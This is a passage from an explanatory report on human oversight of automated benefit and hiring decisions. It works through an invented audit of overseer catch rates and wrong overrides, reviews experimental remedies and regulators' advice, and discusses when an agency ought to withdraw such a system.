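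The overseers catch 35 of the 100 errors. With a sample of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from roughly 26 to 45 percent. They also wrongly change 16 of the 400 correct recommendations, or 4 percent. Earlier checks put the program's real error rate at 8 percent, so the net-gain formula from the discussion of theory gives:

0.08 × 0.35 − 0.92 × 0.04 = −0.0088

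In a month, the overseers fix 280 of the program's 800 errors but make 368 new ones. Review therefore adds a net 88 wrong decisions and lowers accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points.

The agency can't be certain of that, because allowing for chance in both samples, the effect could be anything from a loss of about 2.8 points to a gain of about 1.0. It can be fairly confident that the review achieves little, but not that it does harm. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 correct recommendations, because they represent 92 percent of the caseload, so the auditors would reduce it most by sampling more of them.

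Telling overseers to be more suspicious tends to increase wrong changes as well as correct ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that act as overseers, uses signal detection theory, which separates how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence the overseer needs before rejecting one (the criterion). A warning to be more suspicious may change only the criterion. Under the standard signal detection model, if these overseers were suspicious enough to catch half the errors, they would wrongly change about 8.6 percent of the correct recommendations, and accuracy would fall by 3.9 points. If they overrode only when they were surer, and caught 20 percent of the errors, they would wrongly change about 1.4 percent of the correct recommendations, and accuracy would rise by 0.3 points.

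An agency that worries much more about wrongful refusals than wrongful payments could still prefer the suspicious overseers. But the overseers would need better information or more skill to improve accuracy by more than a fraction of a point.

The review also takes a lot of staff time. Checking 10,000 cases a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. That requires about seven full-time overseers, if each has some 143 hours a month for files after leave, training and meetings. At ninety seconds a case the agency would need fewer than two, which is why offices are tempted to allow so little time.

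### Changing how overseers decide

#### Judging before seeing the output

The remedy with the most experimental support is to make overseers record their own view before they see the program's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. The last of its three assessments contradicted the evidence. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging than when they judged first.

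The same article reports two earlier studies with similar findings. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and they were most accurate when they made a first estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In the other, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing the advice were less misled when it was wrong, although they still sometimes followed it.

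Psychologists call such a step cognitive forcing because it interrupts automatic agreement, but it doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that were best at reducing over-reliance often frustrated people.

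Judging first also uses up much of the time the program was meant to save. But it gives the office a record that an auditor can check, showing every case in which a caseworker abandoned her own view for the program's.

#### Two independent overseers

The EDPS describes two ways to use a second overseer. The second overseer can review the first's decision, or both can decide separately without knowing the other's view. Deciding separately keeps the first judgment from influencing the second, but it requires a carefully chosen rule for resolving disagreements.

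Suppose the agency in the audit gave every case to two overseers with the same error rates, whose mistakes were unrelated.

| Rule | Program's errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 35% | 4% | −0.9 points |
| Either of two can override | 58% | 7.8% | −2.6 points |
| Both must agree to override | 12% | 0.2% | +0.8 points |

If either reviewer can override a decision, the two catch far more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. In practice, their mistakes would overlap because both read the same file and probably had the same training, so adding the second reviewer would make less difference than the table indicates. It would also double the work to 2,000 hours a month.

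When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework for documenting oversight to a hiring process, they noticed a risk that two formally designated overseers might each assume the other was being careful. Support for having a second overseer comes more from experience in aviation and medicine than from tests with decisions about benefits or hiring.

#### Training on known errors

The EDPS wants overseers to practise on real examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which people who had experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified made-up tissue samples with help from a biased system, and a warning reduced how much of its bias they adopted. However, the warning in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment made little difference, and Sterz and colleagues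 call the benefits of training inconsistent.

Practice on cases the system got wrong probably improves oversight more than a general warning about automation bias. Practice can teach a caseworker what a particular mistake looks like, which would make her better at detecting it, whereas a warning may just make her more suspicious in general.

### Uncertainty and doubtful cases

A program can display a confidence score with each output, for example by marking a refusal as 60 percent certain. The EDPS recommends this, but Sterz and colleagues found the evidence for confidence scores as inconsistent as the evidence for training. The scores help only if they match how often the program is right. If it is wrong in four out of ten cases that it marks as 90 percent certain, the scores will mislead people more than showing no scores at all.

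*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on automated answers only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A link to the payslip that caused a high score may therefore help a caseworker more than a paragraph about how the score works.

Another option is to let the program decide cases where its confidence is high and send only the doubtful ones to people. Sterz and colleagues describe a version in which the program gives a short list of possible answers when its confidence is too low to pick one, and a person chooses from the list. On some tasks this was more accurate than letting people choose freely.

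Having overseers review only doubtful cases can prevent many errors even if the overseers don't improve. Suppose the program in the audit marks 2,000 of its 10,000 recommendations as doubtful, and 500 of the 800 errors are among them. If overseers reviewed only those 2,000, with the same catch rate and the same rate of wrong changes, they would fix 175 errors and make 60 new ones. The agency would make 115 fewer wrong decisions a month than with no review, whereas reviewing all 10,000 led to 88 more. The same seven people could also spend half an hour on each case.

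But 300 errors would go out without human review. The unreviewed decisions would be solely automated, so the agency would need a legal basis for them. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will detect the cases it can't handle. A program that doesn't account for late payslips may assign very high confidence to a false finding that a warehouse worker is hiding income. The agency would therefore have to keep checking a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

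### Authority, workload and the quality of the job

Nobody seems to have tested whether protecting overseers from punishment makes them override more accurately. The case for protecting them is still strong, but it rests on theory and on failures such as the one in Polish job centres, where counsellors feared their supervisors. An agency could test it by ending the extra paperwork for overrides in half its offices and then planting the same errors in all of them.

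In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made assessments before and after seeing an AI system's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the system's answer, and time pressure increased this effect. Barot's (2024) literature review in *Human supervision and decision-support systems* also concludes that people follow the algorithm closely when they have very little time to decide. These findings support setting a minimum time per case, but they don't show that twelve minutes would be better than six.

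Dull oversight work stays dull even when people have more time for it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Part of the tutors' job was to oversee an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each week they read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The project was action research, in which researchers try out changes while they study people at work.

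The tutors found the task manageable but repetitive, and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations
- save them for later
- share them with other tutors
- send messages to students
- receive comments on their own feedback
- see the assistant behave differently, because the researchers had rewritten its instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback

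The eight participants liked the filter and the sharing most. Seven felt more competent at the task afterwards, but all eight remained unsure how much their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a process in which overseers never see the results of their work.

The tutors also contradicted one another, and one noticed judging the same behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations. Nobody had told them what a good answer was. Audits need such a standard too, because an auditor can plant errors only where the organisation has decided what counts as an error.

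The study was small and low-stakes, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new features. It measured how they experienced the work, so it can't show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

### The regulators' advice compared

| Subject | EDPS | AESIA | ICO's *Human review* | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | In live work, as at airports | In test environments only | "Mystery shopping" as an option | Practice in other fields |
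| Which cases people review | A sample may do where volumes are high | Usually every case in high-risk uses | Wherever review is most useful | Judgement |
| Judging first | Worth considering if time allows | No advice | No advice | Experiments, mostly favourable |
| Workload | Sufficient time | No advice | A manageable caseload | Some experiments on time pressure |
| Records | Regular external audits | The system's proposal and the person's final action | Overrides, with reasons | Judgement |

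The sharpest disagreement is over which cases people should review. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many, because harm to someone's rights can be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, a program proposes aid for families and an official checks each amount. The worry about irreversible harm is sound, but checking every case helps only if the official improves the result, and in the invented audit she made it slightly worse. Validating every refusal and only a sample of payments would address the same worry with fewer checks.

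The ICO gives the most practical advice of the three on management. It expects a written test plan with a sample size, target accuracy rates and a tolerable margin of error, and wants reviewers to be independent enough to influence senior decisions. It also expects a process for reopening decisions if a reviewer goes "rogue". Its log of overrides could discourage reviewers from overriding the system, as the paperwork did in Poland. But the ICO also asks organisations to record what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions, which would solve the problem if it also covered cases where reviewers agree with the system.

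None of the three gives the number of minutes a case needs or the share of errors overseers should catch. Much of their advice is sensible judgement that nobody has tested in a benefits office or a personnel department. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Regulators would help produce better evidence if they required deployers to measure and publish how often their overseers catch errors and how often they make wrong changes. Waiting for that evidence before acting would leave people unprotected. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can pass as compliant.

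### When to withdraw the system

The EDPS argues that oversight can't fix a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights. It thinks organisations should reject, for example, software that supposedly reads job applicants' emotions. Auditing such software wouldn't help, since even a perfect overseer would have no sound output to approve.

For other systems, the answer depends on test results, and the agency should set its limits before it sees those results. It might decide to suspend the program if overseers catch fewer than half of the planted errors. The agency in the audit would then have to suspend its program, because the top of its confidence interval is 45 percent. If it chose the limit afterwards, it would be tempted to pick a lower one, such as 30 percent.

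Suspension can be partial. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital stops using a diagnostic tool for the affected conditions, reports the problem to the vendor and keeps using the tool elsewhere. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and how long to use it while developers fix the fault.

The agency also has to compare the program with whatever would replace it. If caseworkers deciding alone would get 12 percent of claims wrong, withdrawing a program that gets 8 percent wrong would add 400 errors a month. The audit might then be a better reason to redesign the review than to drop the program.

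A fallback also needs enough staff. If deciding a claim by hand takes half an hour, 10,000 claims a month take 5,000 hours, or about 35 caseworkers. An agency that has kept only seven can stop the program, but most claimants would then wait months for a decision.
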